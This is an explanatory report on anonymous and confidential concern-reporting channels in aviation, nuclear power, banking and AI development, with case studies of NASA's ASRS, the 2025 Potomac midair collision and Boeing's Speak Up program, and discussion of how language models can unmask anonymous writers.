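# Anonymous Concern-Reporting Channels in Aviation, Nuclear Power, Banking and AI, and How to Check That They Work

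## What an anonymous reporting channel does and what it means for one to work

An anonymous reporting channel is an established way for people at work to report a danger or misconduct outside their line of management without giving their names. It can be a telephone hotline, a web form, an office inside the company or an agency outside it. Most of the law and research on the subject uses the term "whistleblowing" for such reporting, though many companies prefer "speaking up". Aviation, nuclear power and banking have long used these channels. They are newer to developers of large AI models, and California now requires the largest developers to have one.

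The legal duty extends well beyond those industries. US companies covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 must provide for anonymous reporting, as the anti-corruption organization Transparency International notes in *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires private employers with 50 or more workers to set up an internal channel, but largely leaves the handling of anonymous reports to each country's law. Anyone can check whether a company has a channel, but it is much harder to find out whether the channel works, as following a single report shows.

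### The path of one report

In an invented case, an engineer named Ruth works at an AI developer that will release a new model in three weeks. One of the company's safety tests measures whether the model gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Ruth sees in the logs that her team ran the test on an older version, but the draft safety report lists the new version as passing. At a Tuesday meeting of five people, a colleague mentions the mix-up, and the manager decides to leave the report unchanged and repeat the test after the release. Ruth says nothing at the meeting, but that evening she considers reporting what happened.

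The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guideline *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021) divides the handling of a report into four steps: receiving it, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. Ruth's report can be lost at any of these steps. It can also be lost before the first, in which case there is no file on it. She may not think that a wrong version number counts as something to report. She may not know about the channel, or she may expect trouble if she uses it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "chilling effect" for conditions that may keep workers from raising concerns. Examples in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* include supervisors who discourage reports and incentive policies that encourage fewer of them.

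Even if Ruth fills in the web form, her message may land in a mailbox that nobody reads. The EU directive requires an acknowledgment within seven days, so if she hears nothing by then, she at least knows that something has gone wrong.

The next step is triage, in which someone decides what kind of problem this is, how urgent it is and who should look at it. A compliance officer with no technical training could easily mistake "wrong model version" for a paperwork complaint and give it low priority. Worse, the officer could forward it to the head of the department concerned, who is Ruth's manager's boss. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring an impartial person or department to follow up.

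ISO defines an investigation as a systematic, independent and documented process for establishing the facts. Ruth's investigator needs to know which test, log and version she is reporting. If Ruth wrote only that "the safety testing isn't honest", and nobody can ask what she meant, the case will probably close for lack of information. It may also close because the investigator asked the manager, got a confident answer and stopped.

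If the investigator confirms the main claim, the report is substantiated, but the model is still untested. Someone with the authority to rerun the test or hold the release has to do so soon. The directive allows three months from the acknowledgment for feedback to the sender. The NRC aims to finish evaluating its simpler cases within six months, although it asks a plant's operator to act immediately when a concern raises a significant and urgent danger. Ruth's company could meet the European deadlines and still not give her an answer until two months after the model went on sale.

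The last step is the reply. If Ruth hears nothing, she can't tell whether the problem was quietly fixed or nobody opened her report, and she has little reason to use the channel again or recommend it to a colleague.

### Anonymous, confidential and de-identified reports

The recipient of an anonymous report never learns who sent it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows the sender's name and promises not to reveal it. People often use the two terms interchangeably. ISO's version of the promise of confidentiality allows disclosure to those who need to know, with the sender's consent, or where the law requires it. De-identification happens later, when someone who has received and checked a report removes the names and other identifying details before passing it on.

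Anonymity gives the strongest protection at the start and makes nearly everything afterwards harder. Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* lists the practical trouble: the recipient usually cannot get back to the sender, and so struggles to clarify what happened. The NRC accepts reports without names and gives them the same type of review, but it prefers to have a name and telephone number, so that it can ask questions and send its findings. (It also warns that many of its telephones display the caller's number and that staff may record it, so a caller who gives no name may still not be anonymous.)

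Anonymity also weakens a reporter's protection against retaliation. If Ruth's manager works out who wrote the report and gives her a bad performance review, she will have to show that the review was a response to the report. Some organizations warn that anonymous reporters may not get the same support as confidential ones, because no document links them to the disclosure. Transparency International says the law should fully protect people who report anonymously and are later identified without their consent.

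A confidential report avoids most of this, but the reporter has to trust the recipient with their name. More people tend to learn the name as a case goes on, and sometimes the process requires disclosing it. A nuclear worker who complains of retaliation, meaning any harm at work for having raised a concern, should expect the employer to learn about the complaint and who made it once the NRC or the Department of Labor investigates.

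De-identification lets the recipient ask the sender questions first and hide the sender's identity afterwards. The NRC does a version of this when it asks a plant's operator to evaluate a technical concern without giving names or other identifying information. But Stopline's *Pros and cons of anonymity for whistleblowers*, a hotline operator's guide, warns that heavy redaction can leave too little information for the people who have to act on the report.

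### Messages in both directions

Many of the drawbacks of anonymous reporting arise because nobody can write back to the reporter, and outside hotline companies sell a service that addresses this. The employer hires such a company to host a web form and a telephone line. When Ruth submits her report, the system gives her a PIN and a password. The employer's investigator uses the same system to ask which log file she means. A few days later Ruth logs in from her own computer and answers, and the investigator reads her reply without learning her name. One nuclear operator's *Nuclear Employee Concerns Program* page offers a hotline hosted by an outside firm for staff who would rather report anonymously.

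In *Improving the investigation of anonymously reported concerns*, the hotline vendor NAVEX says that getting a missing detail quickly can decide whether a serious allegation gets a thorough investigation or ends a month later for lack of information. Two-way contact may also make anonymous senders more credible to investigators. For *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020) showed investigators simulated exchanges with whistleblowers. The investigators found anonymous senders less credible than named ones when messages ran only one way, but with two-way messages the difference was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't prove there was no difference, and real cases are messier than simulated ones, but the result favors building in the reply function.

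It helps only if the sender comes back. In 2025, senders returned to just 31% of anonymous reports at the median organization in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). Each answer Ruth gives also narrows down who she might be.

### The anonymity set

Leaving her name off a report protects Ruth only to the extent that other people could have written it. Those people, together with Ruth, are the anonymity set. The term comes from computer privacy. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, by Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, defines a person as anonymous when an observer cannot identify that person within a set of others. Bortzmeyer uses this definition in a draft for a research group on human rights and internet protocols.

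The set shrinks quickly. Suppose 40 people at Ruth's company can open the test logs. Five people attended the Tuesday meeting, and three of them, including the manager, can open the logs.

- A report that mentions only the wrong version could have come from any of 40 people.
- A report that mentions only what the manager decided on Tuesday could have come from five, or four without the manager.
- A report that mentions both leaves two.

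The third report nearly identifies Ruth, but it is also the most useful of the three because it tells the investigator where to look and shows that the manager knew. Advice to "include as much detail as possible" therefore helps the investigation but puts the sender at risk. The manager may also wrongly suspect the other person, who could be harmed as a result. This is why ISO includes "perceived" whistleblowers among the people an organization should protect.

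Writing style can shrink the set further. Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024), in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle*, built a semi-automated tool for removing identifying information from reports, because both the content and the style of a text can identify a whistleblower. Language models have since made the problem worse. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave Qwen2.5-72B, now an old model, the title and abstract of a scientific paper along with five possible authors from the same field. The model ranked the right author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and 11% for graduate researchers given the same task.

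*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that a current model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the writer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, without a list of candidates. Accuracy depended heavily on how much of the person's writing was probably in the model's training data. A second model, Opus 5.5, named the right person for fewer than 2% of texts by writers it rated as completely unfamiliar. So an AI researcher with years of papers and blog posts runs a much larger risk of being identified than a plant technician who has published nothing. But an employer also holds years of everyone's email. Neither experiment tested a model that had a handful of suspects and samples of their private writing, though identifying the writer that way would probably be no harder. Desai and colleagues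 also found that having an AI system rewrite the report first helps only partly.

### Who runs the channel

An employer's own channel is closest to the problem. The NRC encourages nuclear workers to go to their employers first, because the employer is responsible for safe operation and can usually fix things fastest. But the employer can also punish the sender, and a true report may embarrass it. If the employer hires a hotline company, that company takes in the report, but the employer still decides what to do about it. The EU directive accordingly treats a contractor-run channel as internal and applies the same safeguards.

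A regulator's channel sends the report to someone who can compel a correction. EU countries must designate authorities to run independent and autonomous external channels, and these authorities must tell the sender the final outcome of an investigation. But a regulator can act only within its field. The NRC rejects concerns about matters like ordinary workplace safety or refers them elsewhere, and it may need the employer's help to evaluate the concerns it keeps.

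The last option is a neutral third party that neither employs the sender nor enforces rules against anyone, as NASA does for American pilots. Such a body has little reason to punish the sender or hide the problem, but it generally has to persuade someone else to fix it.

### Four questions

Ruth's case suggests what to ask of any channel, whoever runs it.

1. Can people find and use it? This includes contractors and night shifts, and people unsure whether their problem counts.
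2. Does it protect their identity? The name matters here, and so do the caller's number, the details in the text and the number of people who get to read it.
3. Does someone able and independent investigate and fix the problem? Ruth needs an investigator who understands model testing and does not answer to her manager, and then a person who can stop a release.
4. Do reporters go unpunished and hear back? Punishment covers far more than dismissal. ISO's list of harms includes transfers, isolation, lost chances of promotion and revealing the whistleblower's identity.

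A channel can pass one of these and fail another. The company might keep Ruth's name secret but still release the model untested, or it might fix the test within a day and then force her out of her job by the summer.

### Why counting reports is not enough

The number of reports is the figure most readily available to companies, but they can't use it to answer any of the four questions. Ten reports in a year may mean that staff reported all of ten problems or only ten of a hundred. No reports may mean that the workplace is safe or that everyone in it is afraid. A sudden rise may mean more trouble, or more trust after a good investigation.

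Even a channel's name seems to affect how many calls it receives. The Journal of Accountancy cites older research in which lines with names like "Hotline" received about four calls a year per 1,000 employees, and lines with names like "Help Line" received about 23. Many of the extra calls were presumably questions, and companies that choose the friendlier name may differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't show that the second group had six times the misconduct.

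The best evidence on what report counts mean comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two professors who obtained internal reporting records from more than 900 public companies. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), they describe two theories of why a company might have more reports. It might have more problems, or it might be better at noticing the problems that every company has. They found that an increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies differ) in use of the channel went with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. They found no sign that heavier use went with more reports to regulators.

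This fits the second theory better. It does not show that the reports prevented the lawsuits, since the heavier users were also older and more profitable and may have been better run. An average over 900 companies also cannot show which theory fits any one of them. Still, the finding makes a low count a poor target. In an article that NAVEX (2018) reposted, the researchers recall hearing of many leadership teams whose stated goal was zero reports, which a company can reach by not telling its employees that the channel exists.

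Checking a channel therefore takes other evidence, of which there are five main kinds:

- Test reports are invented but plausible reports that a checker sends through the channel to see whether anyone answers, how fast and how well.
- Case tracing follows a sample of real reports through the files from receipt to correction.
- Surveys and interviews reach the people who stayed silent, although Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, caution that intending to report and actually reporting are different things and may have different causes.
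- Outcome statistics cover matters such as the share of substantiated reports and the time to close a case, and depend on what the compiler counts; NAVEX, for instance, leaves cases with "insufficient information" out of its substantiation rate.
- Comparison with complaints made outside looks for concerns that went to a regulator instead, which in nuclear power, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, happens when workers feel unable to approach management or have had an unsatisfactory answer from it.

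## How NASA handles pilots' safety reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes confidential reports of hazards and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and anyone else involved in American aviation. NASA has run it since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and can suspend a pilot's license, pays for the system and has agreed not to ask who uses it.

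### Why the FAA gave the job to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too soon and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

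The FAA first tried to collect pilots' safety reports itself, through a program that opened in the spring of 1975. Its original form promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days, but pilots still had to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, by the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognized that its enforcement role would make people less likely to trust the program. In August 1975 it signed an agreement with NASA, which had researchers who studied human error and no power to fine or suspend anyone. NASA would keep pilots' names from the FAA, so pilots no longer had to trust the FAA to ignore what it knew about them.

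### From the form to the database

Suppose an airline captain mishears an altitude and descends 500 feet too low. That evening the captain fills in a NASA form, online or on paper. The identity strip at the top has the captain's name and contact details, so the report is confidential rather than anonymous.

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They first check for crimes and accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. NASA leaves the reporter's name on both kinds of report.

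The analysts sort all the other reports into broad categories, combine those about the same event and pick out some for closer study. An analyst can telephone the captain about anything unclear, such as whether another flight had a similar call sign, but only while NASA still has the strip.

NASA then stamps the strip with the date and sends it back to the captain as a receipt, without keeping a copy. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the captain or anyone else involved, and NASA destroys the original report. After that, NASA has no record of the sender to lose or hand over, and no way to tell the captain what came of the report. The nearest thing to a reply is *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter of report excerpts and lessons, which is read more than 1.5 million times a year.

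When a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. Urgent matters go out as Alert Bulletins and lesser ones as For Your Information notices, and NASA discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. NASA cannot order anyone to act. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint, enlarge and move an "X" on a piece of closed pavement. Another alert led the FAA to correct a holding pattern whose direction differed between the pilots' and controllers' charts. NASA chose these examples as successes, so they don't show how often alerts work.

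Finally, NASA adds some reports to a searchable public database, which has reports going back to 1988. Fewer than 20% are included, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports in it.

### What the immunity covers

The captain has two separate protections. One is a federal regulation on the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, 14 CFR 91.25, which forbids the FAA from using a report sent to NASA, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. This protection does not cover accidents or criminal offenses.

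The other protection matters when the FAA hears about the descent from someone else, such as the controller who saw it on radar. The FAA can then open a case and find that the captain broke a rule. But under an advisory circular numbered AC 00-46F, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension if the captain meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
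- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competency.
- The FAA has not found the captain in violation of its rules in any enforcement action during the five years before the incident.
- The captain can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day they became aware of it or should have.

The returned strip is proof that the last condition was met. The finding of a violation still stands, so a captain who avoids a suspension this way normally cannot do so again for five years.

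Some pilots have lost the waiver because it covers only inadvertent violations. In a case published by Justia, a federal appeals court upheld the suspension of a pilot named Booher, who had filed a report but did not contest that one of his violations was deliberate. The law firm Shackelford describes a harder case. The NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, agreed that a pilot's conduct was not deliberate but found that it was not inadvertent either.

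Both protections apply only to action by the FAA. The captain has to rely on NASA having kept the name secret for protection against an angry employer. Controllers covered by a separate FAA program cannot use the circular's waiver.

Even so, limited immunity gives the captain a good reason to report. The captain loses only the time it takes to write the report if the FAA never learns of the descent, and the receipt may prevent a suspension if it does. The captain often has to decide before knowing whether anyone noticed, so filing is a sensible precaution. The FAA calls the immunity an incentive. It gives up some penalties in return for an account of why the mistake happened, which often only the person who made it can provide.

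Waiving penalties in exchange for reports would do little for Ruth, the AI engineer in the earlier example, because she has broken no rule. She would also be reporting a deliberate decision by her manager.

### What the report numbers can show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. In February 2026, a slower month, NASA received 8,846 reports. Airline and air taxi pilots wrote 4,695 of them, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, controllers 266 and mechanics 260. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, 13 of them about airports. Since 1976 it has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Many reports probably describe a personal slip or a hazard that NASA has already raised, so the low ratio is less alarming than it looks.

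These figures cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, because the system excludes accidents. Calculating a rate of near misses would require knowing what share of them people report, and that share differs between groups and changes over time. Immunity probably draws more reports of broken rules than of hazards in which nobody broke a rule. Reports also rise and fall with the amount of flying. They fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced flying, so the drop does not mean that each flight became 39% safer.

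Safety reports are much better evidence that a hazard exists, and of how it arises, than of how common it is. Even a program that knows its members well can have trouble explaining a change in the number of reports. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting program for charter operators and other members, received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025, according to its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists the season, better training and safer flying as possible reasons, but also says that members may have been reporting less.

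### The airlines' programs and Britain's CHIRP

The charter program is one of many Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), through which airlines, repair stations and other employers take reports from their staff. A pilot's ASAP report goes to a committee of company, union and FAA representatives. If they agree to accept it, the FAA will generally take no action over an apparent violation, and the committee usually works out a correction, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. If they reject it, the reporter may face FAA enforcement.

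According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report must be timely and detailed to be accepted, and any violation must be inadvertent and free of gross negligence. Reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification do not qualify. Nobody can use an accepted report as the basis for discipline.

ASAP reports go to people a pilot might well prefer to avoid, but those people can change the airline's training or procedures, while NASA can only write to the airline. Pilots can use both, because ASAP can pass copies of their reports to NASA. Air traffic controllers have a similar program, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), run by the FAA branch that employs them. Manufacturers have internal channels too, such as Boeing's Speak Up.

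Britain's CHIRP, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme, is closer to NASA's system. It dates from 1982, and NASA lists it among the foreign systems that apply the ASRS model. CHIRP also publishes lessons from the reports it receives. The UK CAA's *CHIRP Drone/UAS FEEDBACK Edition 15* (2026) announces a bulletin covering four reports, including one about a drone that flew away and one about an operator who accidentally flew a drone out of sight.

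### How anyone knows that the system works

NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has prevented. It points instead to changes that reports helped bring about, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits what crews may do and talk about during critical phases of flight. Other influences also contributed to such changes, so it is hard to say what would have happened without ASRS.

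According to the FAA's circular, there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The claim is believable, even though the FAA sponsors the program and has an interest in making it. NASA holds each name only briefly, and a pilot punished because of a leak would have good reason to make it public.

A "breach" here presumably means that NASA disclosed a reporter's name, so it would not include a colleague recognizing a story in the database. In one public report from April 2024, a pilot landing at Reagan Washington National Airport describes a collision-avoidance alert caused by a helicopter below. Airliners there received fewer than two alerts a month telling pilots how to maneuver away from a helicopter, so someone with access to the flight recordings could probably narrow the possible reporters to a few crews.

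An advisory committee meets periodically to evaluate the system, but it is not fully an outside reviewer because its members come from the aviation community and include NASA and the FAA. In June 2025, AOPA encouraged pilots to answer a federal request for comments on how effective ASRS is. Such comments mostly come from people who already know the system, and they can't show which events it misses. To find those, a reviewer needs a second record of the same events, such as radar data. The NTSB compared radar data with the reports after a collision in January 2025.

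### The warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and PSA Airlines Flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was on Route 4, which followed the river's east bank and passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying over the bank at the route's maximum of 200 feet was only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal glide path, and the gap shrank if the helicopter strayed farther over the water.

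The NTSB found reports of earlier close calls in five of the six systems that should have held them. The table counts close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport, except for the near midair collision database, where the count covers all aircraft.

| System | Who could see the reports | Close calls | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP (airline pilots) | The airlines, and a data-sharing program run by the FAA and industry | 85 | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 |
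| ATSAP (controllers) | The FAA's air traffic branch and the data-sharing program | 26 | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | The FAA's air traffic branch and the data-sharing program | 90 | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 |
| FAA near midair collision database | The public until 2021, then only the FAA's safety branch | 30 | Jan 1987–Mar 2021 |
| ASRS | The public | 33 | 1988–2024 |
| Army near-miss system | The Army | 0 | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 |

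Some of these reports describe the same events. Even allowing for that, the NTSB concluded that people had reported more than 18 close calls a year in the four years before the collision.

Radar showed far more encounters, though the early counts conflicted, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by the head of the NTSB group that gathered the data. Airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. Most of these were probably not near misses, since the pilots may have had each other in sight. A tighter measure, 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, gives 85 encounters in 39 months, or about 26 a year. Nobody has matched these encounters to individual reports, but judging by these numbers, too little reporting by airline pilots does not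 seem to have been the main problem.

ASRS alone would have given a much weaker warning. Its database held less than one relevant report a year, though NASA may have received others that it did not enter. The reports in the database described the danger well. Controllers wrote about the difficulty of handling helicopters and airplanes at the same time, as one controller was doing on the night of the collision. Other reports described helicopters above their altitude limit and evasive turns on the way to runway 33. The pilot who wrote in April 2024, nine months before the collision, had passed about 300 feet above an unseen helicopter without any warning from controllers. The pilot asked for better separation along the river.

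These warnings changed so little partly because they were scattered. PSA Airlines reviewed its own pilots' reports but had no access to the FAA's radar data on close encounters, and it did not notice a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. Most helicopter operators did not know that they were setting off alerts in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

The Army was not part of the data-sharing program, and its own system held nothing about the airport. Pilots in the brigade involved had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. They told investigators that they felt comfortable raising concerns with safety officers and commanders, so fear does not seem to explain the lack of reports. The NTSB recommended that the Army survey its pilots to find out what was stopping them from filing reports.

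The FAA has less excuse, because it had at least partial access to nearly all the civilian data. Its quality reviewers did not normally search the voluntary reports. An automated system flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classed none of them as near midair collisions. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close" for comparing airports or years.

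Some of the FAA's own controllers saw the pattern. In 2013, after a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet near the site of the 2025 collision, controllers in the airport's tower formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 inland, over a highway. One member remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB found no record of the proposal or any response. In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one at the site of the later collision. The FAA's chart office declined because "hotspot" was a term for dangers on the ground and the chart's specification did not include it. The FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 near the collision site from its charts 44 days after the collision.

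The evidence on retaliation is mixed. Controllers said they felt comfortable using ATSAP, and they had filed 520 reports about the airport on all subjects over more than 12 years. But a former quality specialist at the tower told investigators that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation after repeatedly raising safety problems. Others would talk to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said managers had "squashed" the tower's concerns, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. It may have been fairly safe to file a protected report but risky to press managers in person to act on it. Moving the route required that kind of pressure, which neither NASA nor an ASAP committee could apply on a pilot's behalf.

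The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in one. In September 2026, the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, according to the aviation news site AVweb (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). Two months later, a National Academies report warned of continuing risks at the airport and called for stronger safety oversight (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

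## Boeing's Speak Up channel and the panel that reviewed it

Boeing employees who see something wrong in the factory mostly have to report it to their employer, whereas pilots can send safety reports to NASA, which has no power over them. Since 2019, Boeing has run an internal website called Speak Up for concerns about product and workplace safety, production quality and business ethics. On the orders of Congress, a panel of experts asked employees about the channel in 2023. Accident investigators asked again after part of a new 737 blew out in flight in January 2024. Boeing says employees now trust the channel much more than they did then.

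### Where Speak Up fits

Boeing launched Speak Up after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2019, its board also adopted a recommendation that all safety reports go to the chief engineer for review.

Boeing employees had several ways to report concerns before the company added the website. In a 2022 sustainability report, Boeing listed managers, ethics hotlines and compliance officers alongside it. Some workers in Washington state could also use an Aviation Safety Action Program, similar to those at airlines, that Boeing ran jointly with the machinists' union and the FAA.

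Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) calls Speak Up a "confidential and anonymous" channel. Presumably senders can choose whether to give their names, and so whether their reports are confidential or anonymous.

About 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect airplanes on the FAA's behalf, under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing pays them, but they must act independently of it. They can use Speak Up to report pressure from colleagues. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2022* (2022) also announced an ombudsperson for them, described as a "neutral third party." The ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer, whose office also contains the ODA unit, and so is separate from the managers who want an airplane delivered but not independent of Boeing.

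### How the panel worked

Congress ordered the review in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The panel had 24 members, including specialists from NASA and the FAA, and worked from March 2023 to February 2024. The FAA published the panel's report as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

The panel divided the work among three teams. One read documents from Boeing, which supplied more than 4,000 pages, including over 100 policies and procedures. Another analyzed seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions, the machinists' IAM and the engineers' SPEEA. The third held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA employees. The Boeing interviewees worked at six sites or joined by video, and ranged from line workers to a member of the board. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

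Boeing's main safety document named Speak Up as a preferred way to report, but employees told the panel in interviews that they would rather go to their manager than use any reporting system. A reviewer who read only the policies would not have learned this.

The panel's method had weaknesses. The panel sent every request through two Boeing contacts, and Boeing arranged the interviews. Some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them first. These arrangements probably made employees more guarded, which makes the criticism they did voice easier to believe. The union surveys could have been biased against Boeing, since the unions bargain with it. Panel members also signed nondisclosure agreements that kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report, so readers can't check much of the evidence.

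The panel did not report how many employees distrusted Speak Up. Its description of its methods does not mention sending test reports or tracing real ones through the files. The panel could establish what employees expected to happen if they reported something, but not how often it happened.

### What employees told the panel

Many employees did not know which reporting system to use, or when. The panel could not identify a clear and consistent channel within the commercial airplane business. It worried that the confusion would discourage people from reporting.

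Employees also doubted that Speak Up was really anonymous. The panel recommended that Boeing "enhance and better explain" the anonymity, but did not say whether managers could work out who had sent a report. If they could not, a better explanation might have been enough, but otherwise it would only have confirmed the employees' fears.

Managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also have investigative duties, so a manager might investigate a report from their own part of the company. The panel described this as a possibility and cited no actual case, but the possibility made some employees hesitate to report. The panel asked Boeing to make investigations independent enough that people would not fear retaliation.

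People who submitted reports did not consistently learn what came of them. Employees took most concerns to their managers instead, and the panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. A good manager may fix a problem faster than it could be fixed through a reporting website, but a company that doesn't record these concerns can't tell whether ten people have raised the same one.

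Boeing had reorganized the ODA unit to protect the staff who act for the FAA. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but found that retaliation could still affect these employees' salaries and furlough rankings. Some of the staff said that after they raised concerns, their bosses treated them differently or gave them different assignments they hadn't requested. Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors despite the reorganization. When the panel asked for data on whether the protections worked, Boeing provided none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the protections.

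Going to the regulator did not always help either. FAA employees described cases in which FAA managers, without consulting the agency's own oversight team or the ODA staff, had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both.

### The door plug and the 35 reports

On January 5, 2024, seven weeks before the panel's report came out, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. In September 2023, Boeing workers had opened the plug so that a contractor could replace damaged rivets. Somebody later closed it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Boeing's rules required a "removal record" for such work, which would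 have led to an inspection, but nobody created the record.

Between January 2019 and April 2024, Boeing received 35 Speak Up reports from employees complaining about the instructions for removing parts. By the end of that period it had investigated and closed 25, and the other 10 were still open. Some of the 35 may have arrived after the accident, so they were not necessarily all warnings of it.

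But Boeing had plenty of other evidence. Between 2018 and 2023 the same instructions came up in 16 regulatory compliance cases, and Boeing's own auditors kept finding unauthorized removals. Boeing revised the instructions 11 times in ten years, until they were more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases in which workers needed a record. It began a formal risk assessment in June 2023, which was still under way when the plug blew out, and revised the instructions again in June 2024. The problem had reached people who could fix it, but they acted too slowly, and better anonymity would not have done much to prevent that delay.

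A report about this job would also have been hard to keep anonymous. Badge records show that five members of the door team, including the manager, were at that fuselage on the morning when workers opened the plug. Others worked nearby, some without needing to badge in, but a report that mentioned the missing record and the time would have pointed to a small group. After the accident, Boeing tried to find out who had been involved. A team lead told the NTSB that this made him feel subject to reprisal, and that he had no faith that the feedback systems were anonymous. None of the workers who gave statements said they knew who had opened the plug.

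The NTSB asked 15 factory workers, front-line managers and contractors about the safety culture. Most knew of Speak Up or Boeing's other reporting programs, but few had ever used them. Most were comfortable taking concerns to their managers. A few doubted that a report would achieve anything or worried that it would reflect badly on them, and one manager had some fear of reprisal. These answers were milder than what the panel heard, but the NTSB considered the sample too small to judge the factory's culture.

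The NTSB therefore prepared its own survey, which it planned to launch on October 1, 2024. The machinists went on strike about two weeks before that date and stayed out for seven weeks. In December the NTSB dropped the survey because the answers would no longer have described the factory as it was when workers installed the door plug.

### What the rise in reports can show

Boeing's main evidence of growing trust is that employees are sending more reports. Its *2023 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report*, published before the accident, says that submissions had doubled in a year. The *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* says that they rose by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024 compared with the same months of 2023. The 2025 edition reports a 220% rise in yearly volume. Boeing now says on its website that reporting "nearly quadrupled" between 2023 and 2025, "reflecting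 growing trust in the process".

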